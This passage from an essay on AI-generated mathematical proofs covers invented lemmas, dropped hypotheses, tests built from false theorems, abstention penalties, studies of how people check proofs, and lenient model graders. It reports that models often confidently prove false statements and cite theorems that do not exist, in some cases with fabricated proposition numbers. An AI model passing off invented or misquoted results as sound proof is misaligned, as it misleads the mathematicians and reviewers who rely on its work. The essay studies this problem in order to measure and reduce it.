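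Neither project measured how its reward affected the number of invented lemmas or dropped hypotheses. Measuring this would require training one copy of a model on final answers and another on a grader's verdicts. Experts would then count the errors in both sets of proofs without knowing which copy had written them.

### Requests to prove false statements

A prompt can also discourage a model from admitting failure. OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in the second batch told it to "work very hard" and "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". Taken literally, the second instruction leaves the model nothing to submit if it cannot find a proof. ChatGPT submitted an answer to all ten problems, and the editors' summaries of its five failures do not mention any gaps that it admitted.

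One way to study this pressure is to ask for a proof that cannot exist. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used GPT-5 mini to turn problems from 2025 competitions into false but plausible theorems. An olympiad medallist then refined the results and discarded the unsuitable ones, which left 504. In one example, the task of proving that a polynomial has a nonreal root was changed to proving that it has none.

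Ten models attempted these problems without being warned that anything was wrong. GPT-5 offered a proof of the false statement least often, in 29% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so most often, in 70%. A model sorted the responses, and its labels matched human labels 95% of the time on a sample of 250. Every proof of a false statement must contain an error, but the error need not be an invented lemma or a dropped hypothesis.

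Some models gave more false proofs on problems that were too hard for them. GPT-5 gave false proofs for 48% of the altered proof problems whose original version it had failed to solve, and for 22% of those whose original it had solved. For o4-mini the figures were 63% and 37%, while Grok 4 and GPT-OSS-120B showed little difference. Lack of ability doesn't easily explain GPT-5's 22%, because it had proved the true version of each statement, although another model judged which originals counted as solved.

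The wording of the prompt also mattered. When it told models to check the problem before solving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34 points, to about 36%. In most of the improved responses, the models proved the intended theorem without pointing out that the given one was false. DeepSeek could evidently handle many of these problems but did not question them unless told to. By contrast, the prompts that Guo and colleagues tried asked for rigour in general and had little effect.

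When a model invents a lemma, the false statement comes from the model rather than the user. Petrov and colleagues simulated this by asking a model for a new theorem, replacing its reply with one of their false theorems, and then asking the model to prove it. The rate of false proofs rose by up to 16 percentage points compared with the usual setting. Deference to the user is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the models gave false proofs at least as often when the theorems appeared to be their own.

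Training against the behaviour helped only slightly. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on examples, 90% of which correctly rejected a false statement, and the rate of the behaviour fell from 56% to 51%.

*Beyond Benchmarks* describes BrokenArXiv, a later research-level test. Its makers altered 87 claims from the abstracts of papers dated February to April 2026, so that each altered claim is false if the original is true. A model succeeds if it recognises that the altered claim is false or says that it cannot prove it.

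| Model | Success on BrokenArXiv | Research questions with a final answer | 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 74.1% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 67.0% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 58.0% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.5 scored 34 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the false statements, but only 7 points higher on ordinary research questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost as many research questions as GPT-5.4, but its score on the false statements was less than half of GPT-5.4's. So whether a model withholds a proof depends on more than its mathematical ability. The scores don't show what OpenAI changed, and they date from May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

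Claude Opus 4.6 offered proofs of more than 95% of the false statements, but Li and colleagues confirmed errors in only 1.9% of its proofs of Euclid's propositions. Euclid's propositions are true and have familiar proofs, so the model rarely had to either invent something or give up.

### Penalties for wrong proofs

By introducing negative scores, First Proof made giving up worthwhile in its third batch. Suppose, for simplicity, that a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. A system that is right with probability *p* can then expect a score of

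> *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

if it submits. With a 30% chance of being right, this is −0.4, so the system should decline. If wrong proofs cost nothing, it can expect 0.3 and should submit however doubtful the proof is.

Anthropic's Siege declined five of the ten problems and scored zero on each, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. Three of its five submissions were correct, so at most two were wrong, compared with three of GPT-6 Astra's ten. Despite this caution, the proofs Siege submitted were no more likely to be correct than GPT-6 Astra's (60% versus 70%).

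Siege's abstentions show that a current system can decline hard problems, but they don't show that the penalty caused it to. Anthropic may have designed Siege to be cautious under any scoring rule. Humanize was scored with the same penalty, and every proof it submitted contained major errors. A cleaner test would run one system twice on the same problems, changing only the penalty for a wrong proof in the instructions. Experts would also have to grade the drafts the system withheld, since declining is useful only if those drafts are mostly wrong.

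### Do models "know" about the gap?

In the heat-equation proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly identified the difficulty, calling absolute continuity for every starting state the "key point", but then cited a theorem that does not establish it. The model may have misremembered the theorem, since "almost every" and "every" differ by one word. We can't tell from the proof alone whether it noticed the mismatch.

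The "Quoted Theorem" in Guth's problem is harder to explain as a slip of memory, because it closely matched the problem and came with a proposition number in a real paper. The model may have produced the statement its proof needed, then added the kind of reference that usually accompanies such a statement. It could have done this without detecting that the theorem was missing from the paper.

Some submissions contain both an admission that the proof is incomplete and a claim of success. Momus's solution to an algebraic combinatorics problem begins with a statement that it is only partial, but much of the rest is written as though it were complete. The Princeton team told Abouzaid and colleagues that the program coordinating the run had inserted "Disclaimer" statements into some outputs, so an admission in a Momus proof may not have come from the model.

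ProofCouncil reported gaps in its proof for Guth's problem, and the UCLA harness did the same for the heat-equation problem. These reports are somewhat better evidence. With the right prompts and reviews, the model behind both harnesses can recognise an incomplete proof. But both harnesses presented invented lemmas as known results in other problems, so the model does not do this consistently.

Asking models how confident they are has not done much to reduce false proofs. Petrov and colleagues had two Qwen models answer each altered problem 16 times and attach a numerical confidence to every answer. Choosing the most confident answer did not noticeably reduce the rate of false proofs. Choosing the least confident one, because a model might report lower confidence after detecting a user's mistake, lowered the larger model's rate by 6 points and did little for the smaller one. If these models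 had some internal sign that a proof was unsound, their stated confidence did not reveal it.

A more direct test would compare the model's reasoning while it wrote the proof, the finished proof, and the same model's assessment of the step in a new session containing only that step and the cited theorem. If the reasoning includes a doubt that the proof omits, the model had detected the gap. If the model finds the mismatch only in the new session, it was able to make the check but did not do so while writing. If it also accepts the step in the new session, the likelier cause is poor judgement of when a theorem applies. First Proof has published the logs from its second batch, which would allow a comparison of the reasoning with the finished proof wherever the logs include the model's reasoning.

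## Why do these errors survive a casual reading?

A reader can often check, without looking anything up, that each line of a proof follows from the one before. Invented lemmas and dropped hypotheses tend to pass this check because the evidence against them is outside the proof, in the full statement of a theorem or in a paper that does not contain the lemma. Education researchers studied how people check proofs long before language models wrote any, and their results help explain what a reader is likely to miss.

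### How people check proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates in the first weeks of a course on writing proofs. Each student read four short arguments by earlier students for the same statement: if *n*² is divisible by 3, then so is *n*. Only one of the four was a proof. Another, in simplified form, ran as follows:

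> Let *n* = 3*m*. Then *n*² = 9*m*² = 3(3*m*²), so *n*² is divisible by 3.

Every step of the argument is correct, but it assumes the conclusion and so proves the converse. At first, four of the eight students accepted it and only two rejected it.

Of the students' 32 initial judgments, 46% were correct, 25% were wrong and the rest were "unsure". By the end of the interviews, 81% were correct. Rereading explains only part of this improvement, because the interviewer, who also taught the course, kept asking questions and stopped accepting "unsure" in the last round. Most of the faults the students noticed were local, such as one letter standing for two different numbers. They described their reading as slow and careful, but they rarely commented on the structure of an argument.

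Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians as they judged six short proofs, including the four from the earlier study. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes, but the students did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time. The students spent 55% of their time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians gave more attention to the words, which contain most of the logic. They also looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests that they were working out reasons the author had left unstated.

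The mathematicians disagreed considerably about the other three proofs. On one of them, six voted "valid" and six "invalid". One mathematician thought it was probably valid but worried about the phrase "By the properties of *e*" because of the assumptions "hidden under the hood". Inglis and Alcock could not tell whether some readers had missed a problem or whether mathematicians differ in how much they let an author leave out. A dropped hypothesis could survive a casual reading for either reason.

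According to Inglis and Alcock, the eight mathematicians in Weber's (2008) *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* were unanimous about only two of the four student arguments. Weber also saw them use examples to convince themselves that a step was valid. This is a sensible test, but an invented lemma can pass it. Someone who tried the first dozen values of *n* in the earlier claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime would find a prime every time.

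Some of Weber's mathematicians said that they read a proof quickly for the overall picture before going into details, but eye-movement data do not support this. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line of a proof halfway through their reading time, which is much too late for an initial skim. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, found no evidence of skimming in research papers either. The purpose of reading may not matter much. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences between the eye movements of people asked to check a proof and people asked to understand it.

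An expert reading a proof casually probably reads it in order and considers only what is written, rather than glancing through it. But eye tracking can't show whether the reader also recalls a theorem's conditions, and most of the eye-tracking studies used short proofs.

### What a line-by-line reading leaves out

Inglis and Alcock divide the work of checking a step into three tasks: noticing that the step needs a justification, inferring which one the author had in mind, and deciding whether it is valid. When a proof names a theorem, as in "these integrals tend to 0 by the dominated convergence theorem", the first two tasks are already done. The theorem exists, it is about limits of integrals, and its conclusion has the right form.

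The reader still has to recall all of the theorem's hypotheses and check each one against the functions at hand. For the tall, narrow rectangles discussed earlier, this check required a calculation with a divergent series to show that no integrable function dominates them. The phrase "by the dominated convergence theorem" doesn't prompt a reader to do that calculation, and a reader who has often seen the theorem used correctly may not think of it.

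Checking a proof's overall structure may not reveal these errors. Mathematicians describe a strategy of "zooming out", in which they divide a proof into a few large steps and ask whether these together would give the theorem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the weighted-coin problem passes this test because its plan would work if both of its lemmas were available. Since the answer attributes the lemmas to the literature, a reader in a hurry has little reason to ask for their proofs.

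### Detail in the easy parts

In a human proof, a long, careful passage is usually a sign that the author found the step difficult and worked through it. In many of the June 2026 submissions that Abouzaid and colleagues tested, the detail was in the routine steps instead. A reader who samples a few passages of such a proof is likely to land on careful ones and may conclude that the rest is equally careful.

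Too much detail can also make a proof harder to follow. The UCLA harness's solution in computability theory was correct, but sometimes so pedantic that the referees had trouble following its train of thought. More generally, the quality of the writing was a poor guide to the quality of the mathematics:

| Submission | Referees' view of the writing | Referees' view of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, matroids | Generally lucid and readable | Crucial step missing |
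| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, computability theory | The best of the four submissions | Correct, with important citations missing |
| UCLA harness, topology | Far too long, with a key term left undefined | Correct |
| UCLA harness, lattices | Hard to check line by line | Correct and complete |

These four examples show that a reader who judges a proof by its style can accept a wrong proof or reject a correct one, but they are too few to show that style and correctness are unrelated.

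Selden and Selden observe that mathematicians try to set aside an author's reputation when they judge a proof. But when a proof replaces a check with "by a standard argument", a reader who accepts the phrase without reconstructing the argument is trusting the author to have done so. That trust is often reasonable when the author is a specialist who would be embarrassed to be wrong. The reader has much less reason to trust a model, which may have learned the phrase without learning to do the check.

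In Scientific American's report on the first batch of First Proof, the mathematician Daniel Litt contrasts models with students, who make errors but are "definitely not trying to make errors". "The models are not very honest," Litt adds. The article describes two habits that make mistakes hard to see: citing a published result as though it were stronger than it is, and burying a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. The first often amounts to dropping one of a theorem's hypotheses.

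Litt's wording suggests an intention to mislead, which would be hard to establish from the proofs alone, but the difficulty for readers is the same either way. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said the first round had taught the team how hard it can be to check whether an answer is correct. According to Litt, the models solved perhaps eight of the ten problems between them but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". These remarks are about systems from February 2026. Later models make fewer errors but write more proofs, so experts may spend less time on each one.

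### How the first-batch verdicts changed

The first batch shows how an incorrect proof can survive for a few days even when people with mathematical training are looking at it. In *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, Howlett (2026) reported that the organisers' own tests had produced a confident proof for every problem, but only two were correct. On 14 February OpenAI posted ten answers from an internal model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six had a high chance of being correct. By the time Howlett's article appeared that day, mathematicians had pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. Several answers from other participants that had looked credible at first were also in doubt by then.

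Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to "at least five". The company had believed its answer to problem 2, Paul Nelson's question about twisted integrals, was likely correct. It changed its mind after reading the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

Before posting the proofs, OpenAI's staff chose the best of several attempts for some problems, and for some they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented on it. These steps make a proof easier to read, but not necessarily correct. Familiarity with the subject may have mattered more. James R. Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said that problems 4 and 6 came from fields that many of the team knew, and OpenAI still considered both answers likely correct on 20 February.

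Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, also answered the first-batch problems. Scientific American later counted six apparently correct proofs from Aletheia and five from OpenAI, but experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's six.

We have only two cases, one withdrawn verdict and one disputed proof. OpenAI's announcement does not describe the error in its answer to problem 2, so we can't tell whether it was an invented lemma, a dropped hypothesis or something else. But the episode shows that a team with a strong model, expert feedback and a reason to be careful can still misjudge a research proof.

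### Model graders can be misled too

Experts can't read every proof, so researchers increasingly use language models to grade them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on 435 proofs that three models wrote for competition problems. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. Six models then graded the proofs, with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows how many points each grader's scores were above or below the experts' scores on average.

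| Grader (2024–2025 models) | No aids | Reference solution and marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| o4-mini | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | +1.8 |

Every grader was too generous without aids, especially to weak proofs. On proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3's scores were an average of 1.7 points too high. But on strong proofs, o3 was less generous without aids than with them, so subtracting a constant from its scores would not fix the problem. Research proofs usually have no marking scheme, and often no reference solution, so the results without aids are more relevant to them.

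Even with both aids, Gemini gave its own proofs 1.4 points too many. Self-preference may be part of the reason, but probably not all of it, because the o3 grader also overrated Gemini's proofs, by 0.3 points, while underrating its own by 0.4. Something about Gemini's proofs seems to have made them look better than they were.

Ma and colleagues built their best grader, ProofGrader, by giving o3 both aids and combining five runs. To study its errors, they examined 50 proofs for which two of the five runs had differed from the experts' score by at least 2 points. ProofGrader had given too much credit about as often as too little (10.8% and 12.2%). It gave too much to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used a sophisticated framework, even when their central claims were false. It also did not reliably distinguish serious gaps from minor ones. It treated some fatal errors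 as minor gaps in justification, and when it gave too little credit, it had often required a justification for some tiny step.

A more recent study used errors that people had planted deliberately. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted subtle faults, such as unjustified applications of a lemma. This produced 48 flawed solutions in which much of the surrounding text was sound. Two experts graded them, and the researchers compared their agreement with that of the models. Their main measure was

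> 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

where a difference of 3 points counts nine times as much as a difference of 1 point. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Agreement between the experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53. In single attempts with both aids, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B overgraded by 1.4 to 2.2 points on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash undergraded by 0.7. These models are older than Gemini 4 and GPT-6 Astra, and the results combine all types of planted error. The experts gave exactly the same grade only 58% of the time, so partial credit for a flawed proof is partly a matter of judgement.

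Competition problems are still quite far from research mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used 272 problems that are closer to it, taken from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote proofs, experts scored them from 0 to 1, and seven models acted as judges. One of the judges, Gemini 3 Pro, had also written some of the proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, and the experts passed 67.7%.

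DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, close to the experts' 67.7%, but it made many errors in both directions. Out of every 1,000 proofs, it would pass about 128 of the 323 that the experts would fail and reject about 83 of the 677 good ones. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest judge, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed. At these rates, about one in six of the proofs it accepted was flawed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 75% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

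Some of the errors behind these figures are familiar. One problem asked for the dual of a plane graph, which has a vertex for every face (region) of the original and an edge across every original edge. If the original graph is connected, the dual has as many faces as the original has vertices, but this can fail if the original is disconnected. For example, two separate triangles have 6 vertices, 6 edges and 3 faces (the two interiors and the outside). Their dual has 3 vertices and 6 edges, so by Euler's formula it has 2 − 3 + 6 = 5 faces, one fewer than the original's 6 vertices.

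A human expert noticed that a model's solution never used connectedness and gave it 0.5. GPT-5.2 Pro gave the same solution 0.75, deducting points for an unfinished argument but not mentioning the missing condition.

The main step in another solution was a false upper bound, *d*(*d* − 1)^(*L*−1), on the number of connected sets in a graph where every vertex has *d* neighbours. This is the number of walks of *L* steps that start at a given vertex and never turn straight back, but a connected set can also branch. For instance, if *L* is the number of vertices in the set, a large tree with *d* = 3 has 28 connected sets of four vertices that contain a given vertex well inside it, but the formula gives only 24. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the proof 0.75, and GPT-5.2 Pro gave it 0.5. All three criticised it for stopping early and missed the false bound.

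All seven judges also gave full marks to an algebra proof that the expert scored 0.5. One step was circular, because it assumed that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged in order to prove the same claim. This error is less serious than the false bound, because the claim is true and has a short proof. The map leaves 1 unchanged and preserves sums and quotients, so it leaves every fraction unchanged. A reader who knows this could easily supply the right reason without noticing that the proof gave a wrong one.

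Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the judges reward proofs for looking rigorous and don't follow how the steps depend on one another. The pass rates are good evidence that the judges were too lenient, but weaker evidence for this explanation. The researchers told each judge to return only a number, then asked for its reasons in a second prompt that included the score. The stated reasons may therefore have little to do with how the judge chose the score.

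The judges could also be too strict. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts accepted standard steps left implicit in the proofs, while the models gave lower scores when those steps weren't written out. A judge that flags every unstated condition would catch more dropped hypotheses, but it would also reject many good proofs.

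### What experts with enough time can find

The referees of the second First Proof batch caught errors of this kind, including the misquoted theorem in the heat-equation proof, the "Quoted Theorem" in the answer to Guth's problem, and the UCLA harness's false comparison theorem.

The referees had several advantages over a casual reader. The organisers had recruited them from the relevant fields. They met in person for two days to read submissions of at most 12 pages, and they could ask one another mathematical questions. Their reports also compare the submissions with the problem authors' solutions, so they knew where the difficulty was. One referee of the Möbius band problem was evidently Richard Schwartz, who complained that a solution had cited other people's papers but not his. He would already have known the hypotheses of his own theorem.

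Such checking is slow even for coursework. QEDBENCH's 48 evaluators, who worked in their own areas, spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,360 proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. Research proofs can take much longer, as the referees found when they tried to settle ProofCouncil's unproved claim about matroids.

Neither project can measure how many errors the experts missed, because both treat the experts' verdicts as correct. For some proofs, it may also be hard to find enough suitable readers. One referee thought only the "limited number of experts" in the area could understand ProofCouncil's proof about von Neumann algebras.

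## Which areas of mathematics suffer most?

Models can fail often in a field while rarely inventing lemmas or dropping hypotheses there. Suppose a model fails on 60% of combinatorics problems and 20% of analysis problems. If these two errors cause one in ten of the combinatorics failures and half of the analysis failures, they account for failed proofs on 6% of the combinatorics problems and 10% of the analysis problems. Analysis is then more affected by the two errors, even though the model fails three times as often in combinatorics.

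Most published results by subject are overall success rates. They show where models fail, but not how.

### Success rates by subject

In 2025, Guo and colleagues found that the ten models they tested did worse in geometry, number sequences, combinatorics and probability than in algebra and number theory. Their 200 problems cover nine subjects, about 22 per subject, so one model's score in one subject has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. Averaging over ten models evens out lucky attempts, but all ten attempted the same problems, which may have been unusually hard or easy for their subject.

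School level complicates the comparison further. Seven of the ten models scored higher on undergraduate problems than on either middle-school or high-school ones. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, scored 67% at undergraduate level and 50% at middle-school level. A subject's average therefore depends partly on the level of its problems. Guo and colleagues charted error types by model and accuracy by subject, so we cannot tell from their charts whether hidden assumptions are more common in, say, probability than in algebra.

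Gonzalez and colleagues report a sharper contrast in QEDBench, the collection of university-level problems from February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 100% of the problems on ordinary differential equations but 27.3% of those in combinatorics. QEDBench has 272 problems in ten courses, or about 27 per course, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. On the experts' scale from 0 to 1, Sonnet averaged 0.63 in discrete mathematics and 0.50 in graph theory, while GPT-5 Pro averaged 0.72 and 0.74. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.91 over all courses and did best in most of them, so some of the weakness in discrete subjects is specific to particular models.

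The courses' problems may also differ in difficulty, since they come from various textbooks and qualifying exams. The scores do not separate invented lemmas and dropped hypotheses from other errors. A score of 0 could mean that the proof relied on a hallucinated fact, that it proved a different statement, or that the model returned nothing after three retries.

Analysis has been tested on a larger set of problems, but without another field for comparison. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on proving 200 theorems in Lean, half from undergraduate textbooks and half from doctoral qualifying exams. With eight attempts per theorem, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the doctoral ones. One of the two main causes of failure was "Mathlib hallucinations", errors in using Lean's mathematical library. But the models did noticeably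 better on the same problems in ordinary language, so the low scores partly reflect the difficulty of writing Lean and don't show that analysis is harder for models than algebra.

Research-level collections are usually too small or too uneven to compare fields. IMProofBench, a private set of proof problems, had about 39 when Gonzalez and colleagues described it, or about four per field if spread evenly over ten fields. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* has 100 questions, of which 36 are in algebraic geometry, 22 in algebraic combinatorics and only three in topology. One more correct answer in topology raises a model's score in that field by 33 percentage points. The benchmark's questions also have unique final answers, so a model can get full marks with a flawed argument.

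### First Proof, field by field

The second batch of First Proof, from June 2026, is the only source here that allows even a rough count of the two errors by field. The table combines the editorial decisions of Abouzaid and colleagues with the earlier classification of the 22 failures.

| Field (one problem each) | Passed | Invented lemma | Dropped hypothesis | Unclear | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
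| Computability theory | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Discrete geometry (Möbius bands) | 3 of 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discrete probability (weighted coins) | 1 of 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Metric geometry (maps between boxes) | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stochastic differential equations (heat equation) | 1 of 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Lattice theory | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combinatorial topology | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
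| Matroids | 0 of 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Algebraic combinatorics | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Von Neumann algebras | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The nine errors of the two kinds occur in seven of the ten fields, and no field has more than two. These results cannot support a ranking of the fields, because each row describes one problem and the four results for each problem are not independent, since three of the four systems relied mainly on the same model. Closely related fields also had very different results. All four systems passed the problem in combinatorial topology and three passed the one in algebraic combinatorics, but none passed the one on matroids, which are also combinatorial objects.

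The selection of problems also hides differences between fields, because several models had already failed on all ten in preliminary tests. If models were much better at algebra than at geometry, an algebraist would have needed a harder problem than a geometer to make them fail. The final scores could then be similar in both fields despite the difference in ability.

Three months later, matroids seemed to have gone from one of the hardest fields in the table to one of the easier ones. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that UCLA's Ansatz harness, using GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the matroid problem with about 25 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). Four simplified versions of the harness solved it too. Ansatz needed 281 million tokens for the metric geometry problem, and used 322 million on the weighted coins without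 a full solution. This change depends on verdicts from a model, which might have overlooked an invented lemma.

The same researchers also report, for each problem, how many intermediate claims a fresh verifier rejected after GPT-5.6 Sol had approved its own work. The verifier rejected the largest shares in metric geometry (4 of 12) and von Neumann algebras (5 of 21), and none in lattice theory, discrete geometry or matroids. If the 12 claims in metric geometry were a random sample, the true share of bad claims on that problem could plausibly be between 10% and 65%. The counts include errors of every type, not just invented lemmas and dropped hypotheses.

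First Proof describes the fields in its October round as ranging from geometry and topology to statistics and dynamics. At least one system solved each of the ten problems. ProofCouncil missed only one, so its score can show a weakness in at most one field, based on a single proof. Siege declined five problems, so its results show which problems it avoided but not what errors it would have made on them. Ansatz, now using GPT-6 Astra, solved nine according to its own verifier and failed on a problem about geodesic boundaries.

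Leech and colleagues note that the results OpenAI released in the same month cover most broad areas of mathematics. The strongest models can therefore prove new theorems in most areas. Comparing error rates between fields would also require the model's failed attempts in each field.

### Theorems with many conditions

AI models seem likely to drop hypotheses in analysis, differential equations and probability, because the main theorems in these areas have many conditions and mathematicians often leave some unstated. One of the exam questions used by Pu and colleagues asks for a proof that a closed convex set in a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space contains a point nearest to any given point. This is false if the set is empty. The question leaves readers to assume that the set is nonempty, so the researchers had to add that condition to the Lean version.

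Other unstated conventions in analysis are more harmful. Analysts often treat two functions as the same if they differ only on a set of measure zero. This works for integrals but not for values at a particular point, so Pu and colleagues had to decide which kind of function each theorem was about. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof about the heat equation failed at a similar place.

The figures by subject give this explanation little support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got its perfect score in differential equations, where theorems have many conditions, and did badly in combinatorics, where theorems usually have fewer. Of the two clear dropped hypotheses in June, one was in stochastic differential equations and the other in discrete geometry. The missing connectedness condition that an expert noticed in QEDBench was in graph theory.

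The difference between coursework and research may account for some of this. A course on differential equations teaches a short list of theorems with their conditions, and exercises tend to use them in familiar settings. Researchers more often apply a theorem near the limits of where it holds. The explanation could hold for research in analysis but not for coursework. Nobody has counted dropped hypotheses in enough research proofs to find out.

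### Local pieces that have to fit together

Proofs in topology and geometry often construct an object in small regions and then join the pieces. The pieces have to agree where they meet, and a proof that omits the verification of this has dropped a hypothesis.

Mohammed Abouzaid's question in the first batch of First Proof is an example from symplectic geometry, which grew out of classical mechanics. The setting is a four-dimensional space with two position coordinates, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two momentum coordinates, *y*₁ and *y*₂. If the momenta on a surface are functions of the positions, the surface is called Lagrangian when

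> ∂*y*₁/∂*x*₂ = ∂*y*₂/∂*x*₁.

A polyhedral Lagrangian surface consists of flat Lagrangian faces that meet along edges and at corners. Abouzaid and colleagues ask whether such a surface can always be smoothed if exactly four faces meet at every corner. A smoothing is a family of smooth Lagrangian surfaces that approach the faceted one and are related to each other by Hamiltonian motions, the kind an energy function generates in mechanics.

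The models smoothed the surface near each corner and glued the results together without making them compatible. A simpler example shows why this matters. Take two flat pieces:

- for *x*₂ ≤ 0, let *y*₁ = 0 and *y*₂ = 0;
- for *x*₂ ≥ 1, let *y*₁ = 1 and *y*₂ = 0.

Both are Lagrangian, because all the derivatives are 0. The obvious join, which sets *y*₁ = *x*₂ and *y*₂ = 0 in the strip between them, has no gaps but is not Lagrangian, because ∂*y*₁/∂*x*₂ is 1 there and ∂*y*₂/∂*x*₁ is 0. Rounding off its edges does not make it Lagrangian.

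To repair the join, we have to change *y*₂ as well. Across the strip, *y*₁ must rise by 1 for every value of *x*₁, so ∂*y*₁/∂*x*₂ has an average of 1 there. The Lagrangian condition then forces ∂*y*₂/∂*x*₁ to have the same average. The average of *y*₂ across the strip therefore increases by 1 for each unit we move in the *x*₁ direction, so after ten units it has increased by 10. Because a correction in one place has effects far away, "smooth near each corner and glue" is only a plan until someone has checked that the pieces fit.

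Ansatz is evidently designed with such mistakes in mind. If a plan divides a problem into local parts, the harness lists reassembling them as a separate task and does not count the plan as complete until that task is done.

However, the June results do not show that models generally fail at this kind of mathematics. The Möbius band problem also required flat triangles to fit together into one band that does not cross itself, and three of the four systems passed. The systems could adapt Schwartz's published proof, which already dealt with the shape of the whole band. All four passed the combinatorial topology problem, which asked whether certain spaces are always contractible (able to shrink continuously to a point). They are not, and one counterexample was enough to prove it. Abouzaid's question called for a general construction, so a single example could not settle it.

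### Thin and scattered literature

Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the June systems tended to do best on problems that resembled published results. The Möbius band and computability problems both fit this description. One referee thought an expert who knew two particular lines of work could solve the computability problem in a few hours. In fields with little literature, a model has fewer proofs to adapt and may be more likely to invent the results its proof needs.

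The lattice problem is evidence against this. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, who set it, wrote that there was little literature on the conjecture behind it, and they had worked on it for four to five months in total. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro still each produced an essentially flawless proof. The spaces in the combinatorial topology problem appear to have been completely new, and every system handled them.

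A closely related published proof was not always enough, either. No system passed the von Neumann algebra problem, despite its known counterpart for groups.

Scattered literature better explains why the systems failed to link the weighted-coin problem to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is about sums of real numbers and does not mention probability. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov had predicted that a solver would need "wide-area knowledge" to see the link. This is only one problem, but it suggests that the risk may depend less on how much has been written in a field than on whether the relevant work uses the same vocabulary as the question.

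### Claims that small cases can test

A false lemma about whole numbers or finite graphs may have a small counterexample that a computer can find in seconds, but this is rare for false lemmas about random fields. Models might therefore make fewer errors in areas where they can test their claims.

Some results from First Proof suggest the same. In the organisers' own tests of the first batch, the only two correct proofs were for questions about tensors (arrays of numbers) and numerical linear algebra, where explicit calculation can expose many mistakes. But a nearly identical proof for the tensor question already existed. In the combinatorial topology problem, the human authors spent two to three hours trying to prove that the spaces are contractible, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four systems also found a counterexample.

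Combinatorics is a problem for this explanation because it has more small cases than almost any other subject, yet it was among the weaker subjects in Guo and colleagues' data. It was also by far the weaker of the two extremes that QEDBench reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Small cases help only if the model checks them, and even then they can mislead. Guo and colleagues have a separate label, "over generalization", for proofs in which a model checks a few values, such as 1, 3 and 5, and then declares a claim true for all whole numbers.

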